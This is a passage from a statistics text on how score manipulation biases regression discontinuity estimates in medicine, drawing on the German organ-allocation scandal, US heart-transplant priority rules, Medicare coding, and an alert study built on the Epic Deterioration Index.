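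A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a normal creatinine of 1.0 has a MELD score of 15. If the hospital reports two dialysis sessions, the score becomes 28. The gain is $9.57\ln(4/\text{creatinine})$, which is 13 points at a creatinine of 1.0, about 7 points at 2.0 and nothing at 4.0. A false report of dialysis therefore raises the score most when the patient's kidneys are healthy. The court puts the risk of death within three months at 1% for a score of 6 and 98% for a score of 40.

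The case concerned a transplant surgeon at Göttingen who, six times in 2010 and 2011, arranged for false reports of two dialysis sessions to go to Eurotransplant, the Dutch foundation that allocates organs for eight countries. He also placed two other patients, women with alcoholic liver disease, on the waiting list before they had completed the required six months without alcohol. This broke the entry rule but did not itself change a score. Someone also reported false dialysis for one of these women and a false bilirubin value for the other, but the trial court could not establish that the surgeon was responsible.

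The trial court found no sign that he took improper payments, and did not find that he was mainly trying to do more transplants or improve his reputation. All the patients urgently needed a liver. The value a clinician places on getting a patient treated, $\beta$ in the earlier model, can be very large without any payment, so researchers who look only for a financial incentive may miss manipulation like this.

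The courts acquitted the surgeon of attempted manslaughter, although they accepted that the reports were false. He had been charged over the patients whom his own patients had overtaken on the list, but the trial court found that he had trusted they would get another liver in time. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the acquittal in 2017, noting that patients with high scores regularly received more offers than they needed. The transplants took place in 2010 and 2011, before Germany responded to the scandal in 2013 by making it a specific offence to falsify the patient data used to allocate organs.

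### What the German inspectors checked

After the Göttingen case became public in August 2012, inspectors visited all 24 German liver transplant programmes and examined the records of 1,180 of the 2,303 people who received a liver from a deceased donor in 2010 and 2011. Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014), the federal government's answer to members of parliament, describes their method. Eurotransplant gave the inspectors a list that marked patients with reported dialysis but normal creatinine, who had the most to gain from a false report. It also marked cases where new laboratory values had moved the MELD score by more than five points.

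The inspectors then looked for dialysis logs or bills. If the dialysis had taken place, they asked whether the patient had needed it, and they counted unnecessary dialysis as a violation. A real session raises the score as much as an invented one, so checking only for missing bills would not detect unnecessary dialysis that took place.

At four centres (Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one in Munich) inspectors found what DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by a German bioethics reference centre, translates as "systematic and deliberate misstatements". Inspectors objected to 72 cases in Leipzig, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2013*, an annual report from the medical association of Saxony (Sächsische Landesärztekammer). In 38 of them the hospital had reported dialysis that never took place, and in 34 it had manipulated data about tumours or about how long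 a patient had gone without alcohol. The report adds that in some cases people had put urine, which contains far more creatinine than blood, into blood samples. Laboratory values could be falsified in this way because transplant staff had access to the samples.

Johann Hauss, who signed the Saxon report, had run the Leipzig programme until January 2008. The report states that inspectors found nothing irregular from his time. If so, the manipulation depended on the staff as well as the rule, though Hauss is not a neutral witness.

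At the other 20 centres the inspectors found no sign of systematic or deliberate false reports, but their samples were sometimes small, which weakens this evidence. Berlin performed 195 liver transplants in the period, and the inspectors checked about 10% of them. If ten of the 195 reports had been false, a random sample of 20 would have missed all ten about a third of the time. Eurotransplant's markings should have improved the odds of catching false dialysis reports, but would have helped less with false reports about tumour size or alcohol.

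### Hearts and lungs in Germany

The inspections later took in other organs, and the results suggest that livers were not a special case. Verrel (2020), in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin*, summarises a doctoral thesis that analysed the inspectors' internal reports on 2,153 transplants from 2010 to 2012. Verrel, a law professor at Bonn, supervised the thesis and had himself taken part in many inspections. The reports covered 24 liver, 23 heart and 14 lung programmes. Inspectors judged the violations systematic in five liver, five heart and four lung programmes, or 23% of the total, and in almost 19% of all the cases they examined. (The fifth liver programme does not appear among the four named in 2013; the thesis covers an additional year.)

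For hearts, the manipulation mostly involved the drugs that support a failing heart, since their dose and duration could earn a patient "high urgency" status. For lungs, staff misreported the patient's need for oxygen, six-minute walk results or blood oxygen level. They could also get a poor result from a real blood test by taking an oxygen-dependent patient off oxygen beforehand, testing during exertion, or drawing blood from a vein instead of an artery, since blood in veins carries less oxygen. Some lung programmes had also sent intensive care charts to Eurotransplant that did not match the originals.

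One heart centre gave its patients the drugs intermittently and did not disclose this. It defended the practice by arguing that continuous treatment was out of date. Verrel points out that the treatment periods coincided exactly with the deadlines for renewing high urgency status. A researcher who had only the reported doses would have had no reason to be suspicious, because seeing the pattern required comparing the drug charts with the calendar.

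The 19% figure does not estimate how common manipulation was across Germany, because inspectors examined more records wherever their first sample looked suspicious. It also includes violations that did not affect the score, such as listing patients who had not completed the six months without alcohol, and these made up a considerable part of the objections to liver programmes. Verrel adds that inspectors did not always judge similar cases alike, and that some of their standards came from Eurotransplant's manual and not from the official guidelines. The count of 14 programmes is probably more useful, because it shows that systematic manipulation was concentrated in a minority of programmes. A study that pools many hospitals could easily miss this.

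German inspections now follow a regular cycle and do not require prior suspicion. The latest report from the Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, covers inspections made between December 2024 and November 2025 of transplants from 2019 to 2021.

### Heart devices in the United States

American heart transplants are a case where manipulation does not require falsifying anything. Snyder describes research by Scanlon and colleagues, who found that before 1999 a heart recipient was more likely to be in the most urgent category in areas with more transplant centres. A rule change in 1999 made that category less subjective, and the association disappeared.

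The rules changed again in October 2018. Parker, Chung and colleagues, in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, explain that the new system had six priority levels instead of three. It also required some candidates whose priority depended on particular treatments to show evidence of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the change, the old top level had held too many patients of very different urgency, and centres had increasingly relied on exception requests.

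Two of the treatments that now matter are the balloon pump, a device in the main artery that inflates and deflates to help the heart, and ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors choose whether to use them. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports an abrupt rise in both after the 2018 change. Before the change, 238 of 17,325 recipients (1.4%) were on ECMO at transplant, compared with 679 of 11,764 (5.8%) afterwards. The study reports a 7.4-fold increase in the odds of being on ECMO, although these counts alone imply about 4.4-fold. For balloon pumps it reports a 5.4-fold increase. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices*, which compares recipients in 2019 and 2024, also associates the 2018 change with significantly more use of short-term devices.

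The rise alone does not show manipulation. The new rules were meant to favour the sickest patients, who are more likely to be on a device. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a before-and-after study of high-urgency recipients who were not on ECMO, gives this as the most obvious explanation for the shift. It also suggests that better technology now keeps alive patients who would once have become too ill for a transplant. After the change, fewer patients in the study died or deteriorated on the waiting list, and survival three years after transplant stayed about the same.

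Patients whose hearts are stiff, abnormally thick or malformed from birth provide more telling evidence. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* notes that these patients do not generally benefit from the treatments the new levels depend on. Most were at level 4 when they joined the list but tended to be at level 2 by the time they received a heart, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. Medical need does not explain this well. Some patients may have deteriorated in a way that made a pump worth trying, but a doctor who knew the rules also had a strong reason to try one.

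A researcher cannot tell whether a particular use of a balloon pump was manipulation without knowing whether the patient would have received the pump under the old rules, which no registry records. Registries therefore contain accurate recorded scores but not the latent scores.

Centres can also openly request a higher level through an exception. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that about 30% to 40% of adult listings have an exception. Regional boards approve more than 95% of requests, and many candidates receive a heart before a board has reviewed theirs. Candidates with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting than those who meet the standard criteria, which might suggest that centres overstate their urgency. However, *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that, from November 2018 to December 2022,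 candidates with exceptions had lower mortality at levels 1 and 2 but higher mortality at levels 3 and 4. It concludes that the exceptions were placed at roughly the right levels.

Exceptions are less of a problem for researchers than balloon pumps because the registry marks each exception. An analyst can count exceptions, exclude them, or treat them, much like overrides, as departures from the rule. But an analyst cannot tell from the data whether a balloon pump was inserted to raise a patient's priority or to keep the patient alive.

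### Diagnosis codes and insurers' payments

The transplant cases involve a few thousand patients a year. The largest known case by cost is Medicare Advantage, where insurers search patients' charts for extra diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues cite a projection by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises the US Congress, that extra diagnosis coding would add $40 billion to government spending in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients.

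In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare responded by removing protein-calorie malnutrition and angina pectoris, a type of chest pain, from the model so that payments would depend less on how intensively insurers code diagnoses. It also gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them, so that insurers gain nothing by recording the more serious version.

This case is a poor guide to treatment thresholds. An insurer's payment rises with every increase in the score, so the insurer has no reason to aim for a particular value, and the patients whose scores rise can be anywhere on the scale. A treatment threshold of 10% gives people a reason to change only the scores close enough to cross it.

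### Where researchers looked and found nothing

Some researchers have looked for manipulation and found no sign of it, as with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous 8 to 12 weeks. Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes at 6.5% or more. In *Sick and depressed?*, Gaggero, Gil and colleagues (2023) used this threshold to study whether being told one has diabetes leads to depression. They used data on 13,971 people from six general practices and two hospitals in Badalona, Spain, from 2004 to 2010. They found that a diagnosis raised the probability of depression, mostly among women.

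The estimate would be suspect if patients or doctors had been pushing results over 6.5%. Gaggero and colleagues plotted how many results fell at each value, in steps of 0.1, and saw no jump at the threshold. Patients' characteristics did not jump there either. They expected this because a patient can hardly change an average over two or three months at short notice, and a laboratory produces the number. They note that fasting glucose, an older test for the same disease, responds to stress and short-term changes in lifestyle, so it would be easier to influence.

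About two-thirds of the yearly records belong to people already diagnosed with diabetes, on average a little over three years earlier. Nobody has much reason to push these patients' test results over the diagnostic threshold. Unless the plot leaves them out, their results could hide a jump among patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

People also had little to gain from manipulating the result. A diagnosis usually led to classes on managing diabetes, diet and exercise, which few people would cheat to obtain. Doctors could diagnose someone at 6.4% without changing the result, because they could also consider family history and other conditions. The study therefore shows that HbA1c was not manipulated in a setting where few people would have wanted to manipulate it. People could have more reason to manipulate the same test if an insurer paid for an expensive drug only above 6.5%.

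German kidney and pancreas programmes are a second example, and their patients clearly stood to benefit from a transplant. Inspectors also visited these programmes but, according to Verrel, did not find the irregularities they had found for livers, hearts and lungs. One likely reason is that a patient's place on the kidney list depends largely on tissue match and time since starting dialysis. Time on dialysis is probably harder to falsify, because years of treatment leave many bills and appointment records, whereas the liver rule required only two sessions in one week.

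### Why some scores and not others

Scores seem to have been manipulated where the person who wanted the treatment also supplied the deciding input and nobody compared that input with another record. Including blood tests in a score only partly prevents this. The German surgeons mostly left the blood results alone and manipulated the score through the dialysis entry, which replaced one of those results with a fixed value. A researcher judging a score should therefore also look for any entry by a clinician that can override or multiply the laboratory values.

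Detecting manipulation also depends on routine checks. Before 2012, German inspectors investigated only when they had a specific reason, and the Göttingen case came to light through an anonymous tip. Most of the false dialysis reports would have been easy to disprove, since a hospital that performs dialysis keeps a log and sends a bill, but they went undetected because nobody asked to see the log.

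The stakes were also much higher than for most treatments, and the rule left little room for judgment. Eurotransplant had to follow the MELD order strictly, even if everyone knew that a patient lower on the list needed the liver more. Official exceptions could raise the priority of some patients, such as certain people with liver cancer, but surgeons could not overrule the order. Allowing more discretion may reduce the pressure to manipulate scores, though the American heart transplant system allows many exceptions and the use of balloon pumps still rose.

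The invented clinic falls between these groups. Blood pressure is as easy to influence as intensive care status was, and staff seldom check a reading against anything else. But statins are cheap and plentiful, and NICE's guidance allows a doctor to prescribe one for the man at 9.2% anyway, so manipulation is probably much rarer than in German lung transplantation. It would be more likely if the clinic's software blocked prescriptions below 10%, or if the treatment were an expensive drug that an insurer restricts to patients above the threshold.

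Almost none of this evidence concerns the machine-learning models that hospitals now run on health records. MELD has three inputs and a one-line formula, and the Medicare Advantage model is a set of published weights. Kaur and colleagues tested their methods for handling manipulation on simulated upcoding, calibrated to coding patterns that health policy researchers have found among insurers. There is little direct evidence on whether having many inputs protects a model from manipulation in practice, so someone studying such a model has to check for manipulation at the particular hospital rather than rely on experience elsewhere.

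## How manipulation biases the estimated effect

Manipulation can bias the estimated effect when it makes the patients on one side of the threshold different from those on the other. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrates this with an imaginary trial. A doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, A and B, and plans to give those in A a statin and those in B a placebo. Some patients learn of the plan and go to A regardless of where they were sent. If the doctor doesn't notice, the statin group will include patients who chose the treatment as well as patients assigned to it at random.

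The error depends on who moved. If the most health-conscious patients moved to room A, that room would have fewer heart attacks even if the statin did nothing. If the sickest moved, the statin would look worse than it is. If the movers were no different from the patients who stayed in B, the rooms would still be comparable and the trial would still give the right answer, despite the unequal numbers.

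### Patients moved to just above the threshold

In the invented clinic's narrow band there are 1,000 patients on each side of 10%. Events occur in 10% of them without the statin and 8% with it, so the true effect is −2 percentage points. To keep the sums simple, assume for now that the statin lowers every patient's risk by 2 points, whether the patient starts at 5% or at 15%. (Earlier it prevented one event in five, which comes to the same thing at 10%.)

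Staff now take 250 patients with latent scores well below 10% and raise their scores to just above it. The group just above 10% grows to 1,250 patients, 20% of whom have manipulated scores. The group just below 10% does not change, because none of the 250 came from it.

Let $m$ be the manipulated share just above the threshold. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average outcomes, with and without the statin, of patients at the threshold whose scores nobody changed, and let $\mu_1^M$ be the average outcome of the manipulated patients with the statin. The researcher sees $\mu_0$ below the threshold and a mixture above it, so the jump is

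$$(1-m)\,\mu_1+m\,\mu_1^M-\mu_0=(\mu_1-\mu_0)+m\,(\mu_1^M-\mu_1).$$

The first term on the right is the true effect. The second is the bias, which equals the manipulated share times the difference in outcome under treatment between manipulated patients and the others. The equation is a special case of Lee and Lemieux's formula, in which the jump equals the effect plus a difference in the mix of people on the two sides of the cutoff.

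The table applies the formula to the clinic. In each row staff move 250 patients, and only the patients' risk differs.

| Risk of the 250 without a statin | Their risk with it | Average risk of all 1,250 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% | −3 points |
| 10% | 8% | 8% | −2 points |
| 15% | 13% | 9% | −1 point |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 0 |

Manipulation can bias the estimate in either direction. Patients who own a blood pressure monitor and know the rule may also eat well and exercise, and the estimated effect of the statin then includes the benefit of those habits. But if the formula omits family history, a doctor may raise the score of a patient whose family history worries her, which makes the statin look less effective than it is.

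Researchers can estimate $m$ from their records. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, divide patients into the "always-assigned", whose recorded scores are always above the threshold, and the "potentially-assigned", who could land on either side. If the potentially-assigned are equally common just above and just below, the always-assigned share just above is

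$$m=1-\frac{\text{density of scores just below}}{\text{density of scores just above}},$$

which in the clinic is 1 − 1,000/1,250, or 20%. The difference in outcomes is harder, because the records do not show which of the 1,250 patients were manipulated.

Narrowing the band of scores around the threshold usually makes the bias worse. Take the earlier example, in which one patient in five has a clinician willing to raise a score, up to a limit that varies by clinician from 0 to 0.8 points. If latent scores are evenly spread and every moved patient lands within 0.1 points above the threshold, manipulated patients make up about 9% of those scoring from 10% to 10.8%, but about 44% of those scoring from 10% to 10.1%. A narrow band normally reduces differences in underlying risk between the two sides of the threshold, but here it raises the share of manipulated patients. A larger study narrows the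 confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

### Precise control and precise decision

In the clinic so far, staff have decided where a score ends up, which is precise control. Ishihara and Sawada identify a second way to bias the estimate, a "precise decision", which means choosing whose score to change based on which side of the threshold their latent score fell on. Their example is an exam that only students who failed may retake. No one can be sure of passing the second time, so no one has precise control. But some students who narrowly failed leave that group when they retake the exam, while all those who narrowly passed stay where they are.

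The equivalent at the clinic is a second blood pressure reading for patients who just missed the threshold. Suppose clinicians re-measure 200 of the 1,000 patients just below 10%, choosing the ones they are most worried about, whose risk without a statin is 15%. The new readings vary widely, so few of the new scores land near the threshold. Without a statin, the original 1,000 patients would have had 100 events, 30 of them among the 200 re-measured patients. The other 800 would have 70 events, an average risk of 8.75%. Patients just above the threshold still average 8%, so the estimated effect is −0.75 percentage points. The statin appears less than half as effective as it is, even though nobody chose the new scores and the re-measured patients need not end up near the threshold.

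If some re-measured patients do land near the threshold, they change the estimate only slightly. With 50 of them just above the threshold and 50 just below, the averages become 8.24% and 9.12%, and the estimate is −0.88 points. These patients are split evenly by chance, but the patients who left are still missing from the comparison.

To allow for both kinds of manipulation, let $q$ be the share of patients with latent scores just below the threshold who leave that group. Let $\mu_0^L$ be the average untreated outcome of those who leave and $\mu_0^S$ that of those who stay. Ignoring any who land back just below, the jump is

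$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)+m\,(\mu_1^M-\mu_1)+q\,(\mu_0^L-\mu_0^S).$$

For the re-measured patients, the last term is 0.2 × (15 − 8.75) = 1.25 points. If a clinician instead types in a higher blood pressure for the same 200 patients, so that they land just above 10%, the middle term applies as well. The 1,200 patients now above the threshold have an average risk of 8.83%, and the 800 below it have an average of 8.75%. The estimated effect is +0.08 points, so a useful drug appears to do nothing. The earlier model of a clinician's choice predicts this combination.

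Falsely recording a patient as a smoker resembles the second reading more than the typed-in blood pressure, because it moves a patient from 9.5% to about 15%, far above the threshold. The bias then comes mainly from the patients missing just below 10%, not from extra patients just above, so the formula for $m$ would be misleading. With 800 patients below and 1,000 above, it gives 20%, although nobody just above has been manipulated.

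Repeating a measurement until it qualifies combines the two problems. The man of 60 in the earlier example has readings that scatter around 136 mmHg, and he needs 143. Staff take up to five further readings, stop as soon as one qualifies, and record the last one. They always record a reading just above 143, but they record one just below only if it is the fifth. The recorded value is therefore about seven times as likely to fall just above 143 as just below it. The stopping rule gives staff precise control, even though they cannot control any one reading.

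Ishihara and Sawada present the precise decision as a correction to Lee and to Lee and Lemieux, who say that the design is valid if people cannot precisely control their scores. The disagreement is partly about words, because Lee's formal condition requires the density of each person's recorded score to be continuous at the threshold, and one retake is enough to violate it. A student with an even chance of passing each time is three times as likely to finish just above the pass mark as just below, because a narrow pass on the first attempt stands and a narrow fail does not. Lee's example of harmful election fraud also involves a precise decision, since party workers dispute ballots only when the true count would lose them the seat. The correction is still useful in practice, because a researcher who asks only whether staff can choose the final score would approve a clinic that re-measures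 everyone at 9.8% and nobody at 10.2%.

Missing data can cause the same bias. Ishihara and Sawada count it as manipulation when the threshold affects whose outcomes are missing and an analyst drops those people. If the clinic's 200 high-risk patients had gone elsewhere after learning that they did not qualify, the remaining 800 would again give an estimate of −0.75. Their real example is a study of Romanian secondary schools, which admit students by score. Not all students sit the final exam years later. In towns with only two schools, the density of students with a known exam result was 31% lower just below the admission score than just above it, which suggests that some rejected students never took the exam. In the most selective schools, where nearly everyone takes it, the difference was about 1%.

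### Manipulation that does no harm

Trying to influence a score does not always bias the estimate. The students in the first section could work for a better mark on a hard exam but could not guarantee a pass, and coffee before a blood pressure reading could work in the same way. Suppose some low-risk patients, with an untreated risk of 5%, drink strong coffee before their first reading without knowing what their score would otherwise be. This brings 500 extra patients near the threshold, 250 on each side. The average risk falls to 9% just below the threshold and to 7% just above it, where patients take the statin, so the estimate is still −2. In the table, 250 patients with the same 5% risk pushed the estimate to −3 because staff had placed all of them above the threshold.

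The coffee does change whom the estimate describes, because the patients near the threshold now include the coffee drinkers. This makes no difference as long as the statin lowers everyone's risk by 2 points. If the statin instead prevented one event in five, it would lower the coffee drinkers' risk by only 1 point, and the estimate would be −1.8. That is the correct average effect for the patients now near the threshold, but not for those who would have been there without the coffee.

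McCrary distinguishes partial manipulation, where people influence the score but chance also plays a part, from complete manipulation, where they control it entirely. Partial manipulation is usually harmless, but it also matters when people decide to manipulate. Lee notes that party workers who discard opponents' ballots during a count do not bias the comparison if they have to stop once 90% of the votes are in, because the last 10% are still unpredictable. Similarly, a clinician who rounds up every blood pressure before seeing the risk score is less likely to bias the estimate than one who rounds up after seeing a score of 9.9%, just below the treatment threshold. Ishihara and Sawada prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate is right if nobody can control the score precisely and nobody decides whether to manipulate it based on its precise value.

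Manipulation can be harmless even when someone controls the score, as long as the choice of patients is unrelated to their outcomes. In McCrary's example, teachers give bonus points to randomly chosen students who barely failed. The second row of the table shows the clinic's version. The 250 patients have the same 10% risk as everyone else, and the estimate is −2 even though a fifth of the patients just above the threshold are manipulated.

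Dorn and Yap (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, measure departures from this harmless case with an odds ratio. It compares the odds that a patient is manipulated, given a particular potential outcome, with the odds for all patients at the threshold. A ratio of 1 for every outcome means that manipulation is unrelated to outcomes, so the plain difference between the two sides is correct. In the clinic, 250 of the 2,250 patients near the threshold are manipulated, so the overall odds are 250 to 2,000, or 0.125. If the 250 have an untreated risk of 15%, then among patients who would have an event without the statin, 37.5 are manipulated on average and 200 are not. Their odds are about 0.19, which is 1.5 times the overall odds. This modest link between manipulation and illness is enough to halve the estimated effect.

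Random selection is unlikely in a real clinic, because people usually change a score for the sake of a particular patient. The estimate can be biased even if as many patients move down as up. Suppose doctors move 100 patients with a 15% risk from just below the threshold to just above it, while 100 patients with a 5% risk, who would rather not take a pill, get moved the other way. Each side still has 1,000 patients. The average risk just below is now 9%. The average risk just above is also 9%, but would be 11% without the statin, so the estimated effect is zero. McCrary gives a similar example in which teachers send to summer school the students it would help and spare those it would harm. The average effect of summer school is zero, but the estimate is positive, and the number of students on each side looks normal.

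### Why overrides are easier to handle

A doctor worried about a patient who scores 9.8% can change the score, or leave it alone and prescribe the statin anyway. The second choice is an override, which a researcher can account for.

If doctors prescribe statins by override to the 200 patients just below the threshold whose untreated risk is 15%, those patients stay below it and their risk falls to 13%. The average risk is then 9.6% just below the threshold and 8% just above. Risk therefore falls by 1.6 points at the threshold, while the proportion treated rises by 80 points, from 20% to 100%. Dividing −1.6 by 0.8 gives −2, the correct effect. When the doctors instead moved these patients over the threshold by typing in a higher blood pressure, the estimate was +0.08. Everyone was then treated according to the recorded score, so the proportion treated rose by 100 points, and dividing by 1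 leaves the estimate unchanged.

The division works for overrides because the two sides still contain the same kinds of patient. The patients treated just below the threshold would all take the statin wherever they scored, and they have counterparts just above. Gerard and colleagues show that manipulation makes the two sides differ. The treated patients just above the threshold now include the always-assigned, who have no counterparts just below and can't be identified from the records.

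A clinic with both overrides and manipulation can give a worse estimate than one with manipulation alone. In the first section's example of a fuzzy design, 20% of patients took the statin just below the threshold and 70% just above, and event rates were 9.6% and 8.6%. Suppose staff move 250 patients with an untreated risk of 5% to just above the threshold, and all of them take the statin. The event rate there falls to 7.48% and the share treated rises to 76%. The event rate is now 2.12 points lower just above the threshold than just below it, and the share treated is 56 points higher, so the estimate is −3.8 points. Moving the same 250 patients in the clinic without overrides gave an estimate of only −3 points, because dividing by the smaller jump in treatment enlarges the bias as well as the effect.

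### Whose effect remains

When everyone benefits equally from a statin, it does not matter whose effect a study estimates. The question becomes important once the benefit differs between patients. Return to a statin that prevents one event in five, and to the 250 patients with an untreated risk of 5% whom staff moved to just above the threshold. The drug lowers their risk by 1 point and everyone else's by 2. Dorn and Yap distinguish three effects that a researcher might want:

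| Group | Average effect in the clinic | What the records do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who were not manipulated | −2.0 points | Their outcomes with the statin, because manipulated patients are mixed in above the threshold |
| All patients just above the threshold | −1.8 points | How the manipulated patients would have fared without the statin |
| All patients near the threshold | −1.9 points | Both of these |

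The plain comparison gives −2.8, which is none of them.

Gerard and colleagues study the first effect, the one for potentially-assigned patients, or strictly for the compliers among them when the design is fuzzy. They do so because all the patients just below the threshold belong to this group, so the only unknown is how its members fared with the statin. The 1,000 potentially-assigned patients above the threshold are among the 1,250 there, so a researcher can calculate a range for the effect instead of a single figure. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019), on blood donors, also estimates a range where some people have precise control of the score.

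Regression discontinuity cannot estimate the effect of treatment on always-assigned patients. None of them has a recorded score below the threshold, so the records contain no similar patients who went untreated. This group may be larger than the number of patients whose scores staff changed. For example, it includes a patient with an unaltered score of 10.3% if staff would have raised the score had it been 9.7%.

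Re-measured patients do not fit this division, because a second reading can also fall below the threshold. Ishihara and Sawada point out that the patients just above the threshold whose scores nobody changed are still a fair sample, since nobody re-measures a patient who has already qualified. In the clinic, these are the 1,000 patients with an average untreated risk of 10%, and the effect of −2 is the effect on them. But the researcher lacks a fair group of untreated patients to compare them with.

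For a committee considering raising the threshold from 10% to 10.2%, the relevant effect is the one among potentially-assigned patients. Staff who move their chosen patients over 10% would probably move them over 10.2% as well, so the change would mostly take treatment away from patients whose scores were not manipulated. A clinic manager deciding whether to stop staff from changing scores needs the effect on manipulated patients, because they would lose the statin. A threshold study cannot estimate that effect without a further assumption about how those patients would have fared untreated. This reasoning also treats each patient's latent score as fixed, but a patient who has taken a statin since an earlier visit may have a lower score because of it.

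## Repeated scores and updated models

A patient's score can depend on earlier treatment even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose the invented clinic calculates a risk score at every annual review. A man scores 10.1%, starts a statin, and scores 9.6% the next year because his cholesterol has fallen. A researcher who used only his latest score would place a treated man below the threshold. A researcher who used only first scores would also place a treated woman below the threshold if she scored 9.9% one year and started a statin after scoring 10.3% the next.

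According to *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025), the usual interpretation of a regression discontinuity estimate depends on the score being measured before any action the threshold triggers. Hospitals that recalculate scores all day can easily violate this condition.

### The highest score of a hospital stay

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates whether an inpatient is about to get much worse. According to the 2021 study protocol *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the model runs every 15 minutes on the most recent values of 31 measures in the patient's record and gives a score from 0 to 100. A four-day stay therefore produces almost 400 scores.

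Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated alerts based on this score in four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and physician, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. The researchers tested whether the alert prevented emergencies, which they defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

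The researchers used each patient's highest score, ignoring any scores after an emergency. The highest score is a natural choice because a patient triggers an alert only if that score reaches 65. Any other single score would put some patients on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Among 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65, the alert appeared to cut the risk of an emergency by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). That is a large effect for an alert that required no particular treatment, and its size is very uncertain. With bands wider than 9 points, the interval included zero. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was −0.4 percentage points (interval −6.4 to 5.6).

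### How an alert changes who is just above the threshold

A pneumonia patient's score might reach 66, just above the alert threshold, and would climb to 80 overnight without an alert. A doctor responds to the alert and starts antibiotics earlier, so the score falls and 66 remains the highest on record. The patient is then grouped just above the threshold with patients whose scores would never have passed 66 even without an alert.

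Patients just below 65 never trigger an alert, so this does not happen to them. The group just above 65 therefore also includes patients who were heading for much higher scores and were probably sicker. No one has manipulated the scores in the ordinary sense, but the recorded score differs from the latent score, and the two groups are no longer alike.

Gallo and colleagues looked for signs of this. Bunching of highest scores at 65 would have suggested that alerts were holding scores down, but they found none. Among patients within 7 points of the threshold, they also found almost no delay between the first score of 65 or more and the highest score. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reports that a letter to the journal by Goulden and a reply from Gallo, Geldsetzer and Li later discussed this timing and the choice of bandwidth.

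The short delay between a patient's first score above the threshold and their highest score is weak evidence that the alert did not lower later scores. If the highest score is 66, the first score above the threshold of 65 must lie between 65 and 66, so it is likely to be the highest score or close to it in time, whether or not the alert lowered later scores. If the alert lowered scores immediately, the first score above the threshold would almost always be the highest.

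The study also included a placebo test using scores from before the alerts began, when the software calculated scores but did not show them to clinicians. The estimated jump in emergencies at 65 was 2.7 points (−3.7 to 9.1). This suggests that nothing else important happens at 65, but data from a period without alerts cannot be used to measure how alerts affect later scores. It would be more useful to compare how patients' scores changed after first reaching 65 in the periods with and without alerts.

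### An alert that helps but appears to harm

Hait works out the size of the distortion in a model with two scores per patient. Scores are measured as distances from the threshold, which is therefore zero. Let $X$ be the first score and $Z$ the second score the patient would have without an early alert. An alert after the first score lowers the second one by $K$, or raises it if $K$ is negative. The patient's highest score is then

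$$M=\max\big(X,\;Z-K\cdot\mathbf 1\{X\ge0\}\big).$$

The alert has the same effect on the outcome whether it comes early or late, and every patient stays for both scores.

In the main example, $X$ and $Z$ are independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1. A patient's risk without an alert is 40% plus 20 percentage points times $Z$, so it runs from 20% to 60%. An alert lowers everyone's risk by 4 points.

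Suppose 1,000 patients have a highest score just below the threshold. For half of them, the first score is the highest and the second averages −0.5, so their risk is 30%. For the other half, the second score is the highest, at almost zero, and their risk is 40%. The average risk across all 1,000 patients is 35%.

If alerts did not affect scores, the group just above the threshold would have the same make-up as the group just below. Its risk would be 35% without alerts and 31% with them, giving the correct estimate of −4 points. Now suppose an early alert lowers the second score by 1. Every patient whose first score was just above zero then has a second score below zero, however high it would otherwise have been. There are 1,000 such patients instead of 500, and their average risk without an alert is 40% instead of 30%. The 500 patients who cross at the second score also have a risk of 40%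 without an alert. The alert lowers the average risk of the whole group to 36%, compared with 35% just below the threshold, so the estimate is +1 point even though the alert reduces risk by 4 points.

The table gives the result for other changes in the second score, always with 1,000 patients just below the threshold at a risk of 35%.

| Effect of an early alert on the second score | Patients just above | Their average risk without an alert | Estimated effect |
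|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 35% | −4 points |
| Falls by 0.5 | 1,250 | 37% | −2 points |
| Falls by 1 | 1,500 | 40% | +1 point |
| Rises by 0.25 | 875 | 34.6% | −4.4 points |
| Rises by 0.5 | 750 | 35% | −4 points |
| Falls by 1 for half the patients, rises by 1 for the rest | 1,000 | 40% | +1 point |

When alerts move scores in one direction only, Hait shows that

$$\text{estimated effect}-\text{true effect}=\frac{J}{f_+}\,(m_K-\mu_0).$$

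Here $f_+$ is the density of highest scores just above the threshold, and $J$ is that density minus the density just below. $\mu_0$ is the average untreated outcome just below, and $m_K$ is the average untreated outcome of the patients whom the alerts added to or removed from the group just above. The equation has the same form as the general bias formula for manipulated patients. When second scores fall by 1, alerts add 500 patients with an average risk of 50%, so the bias is 500/1,500 × (50 − 35), or 5 percentage points.

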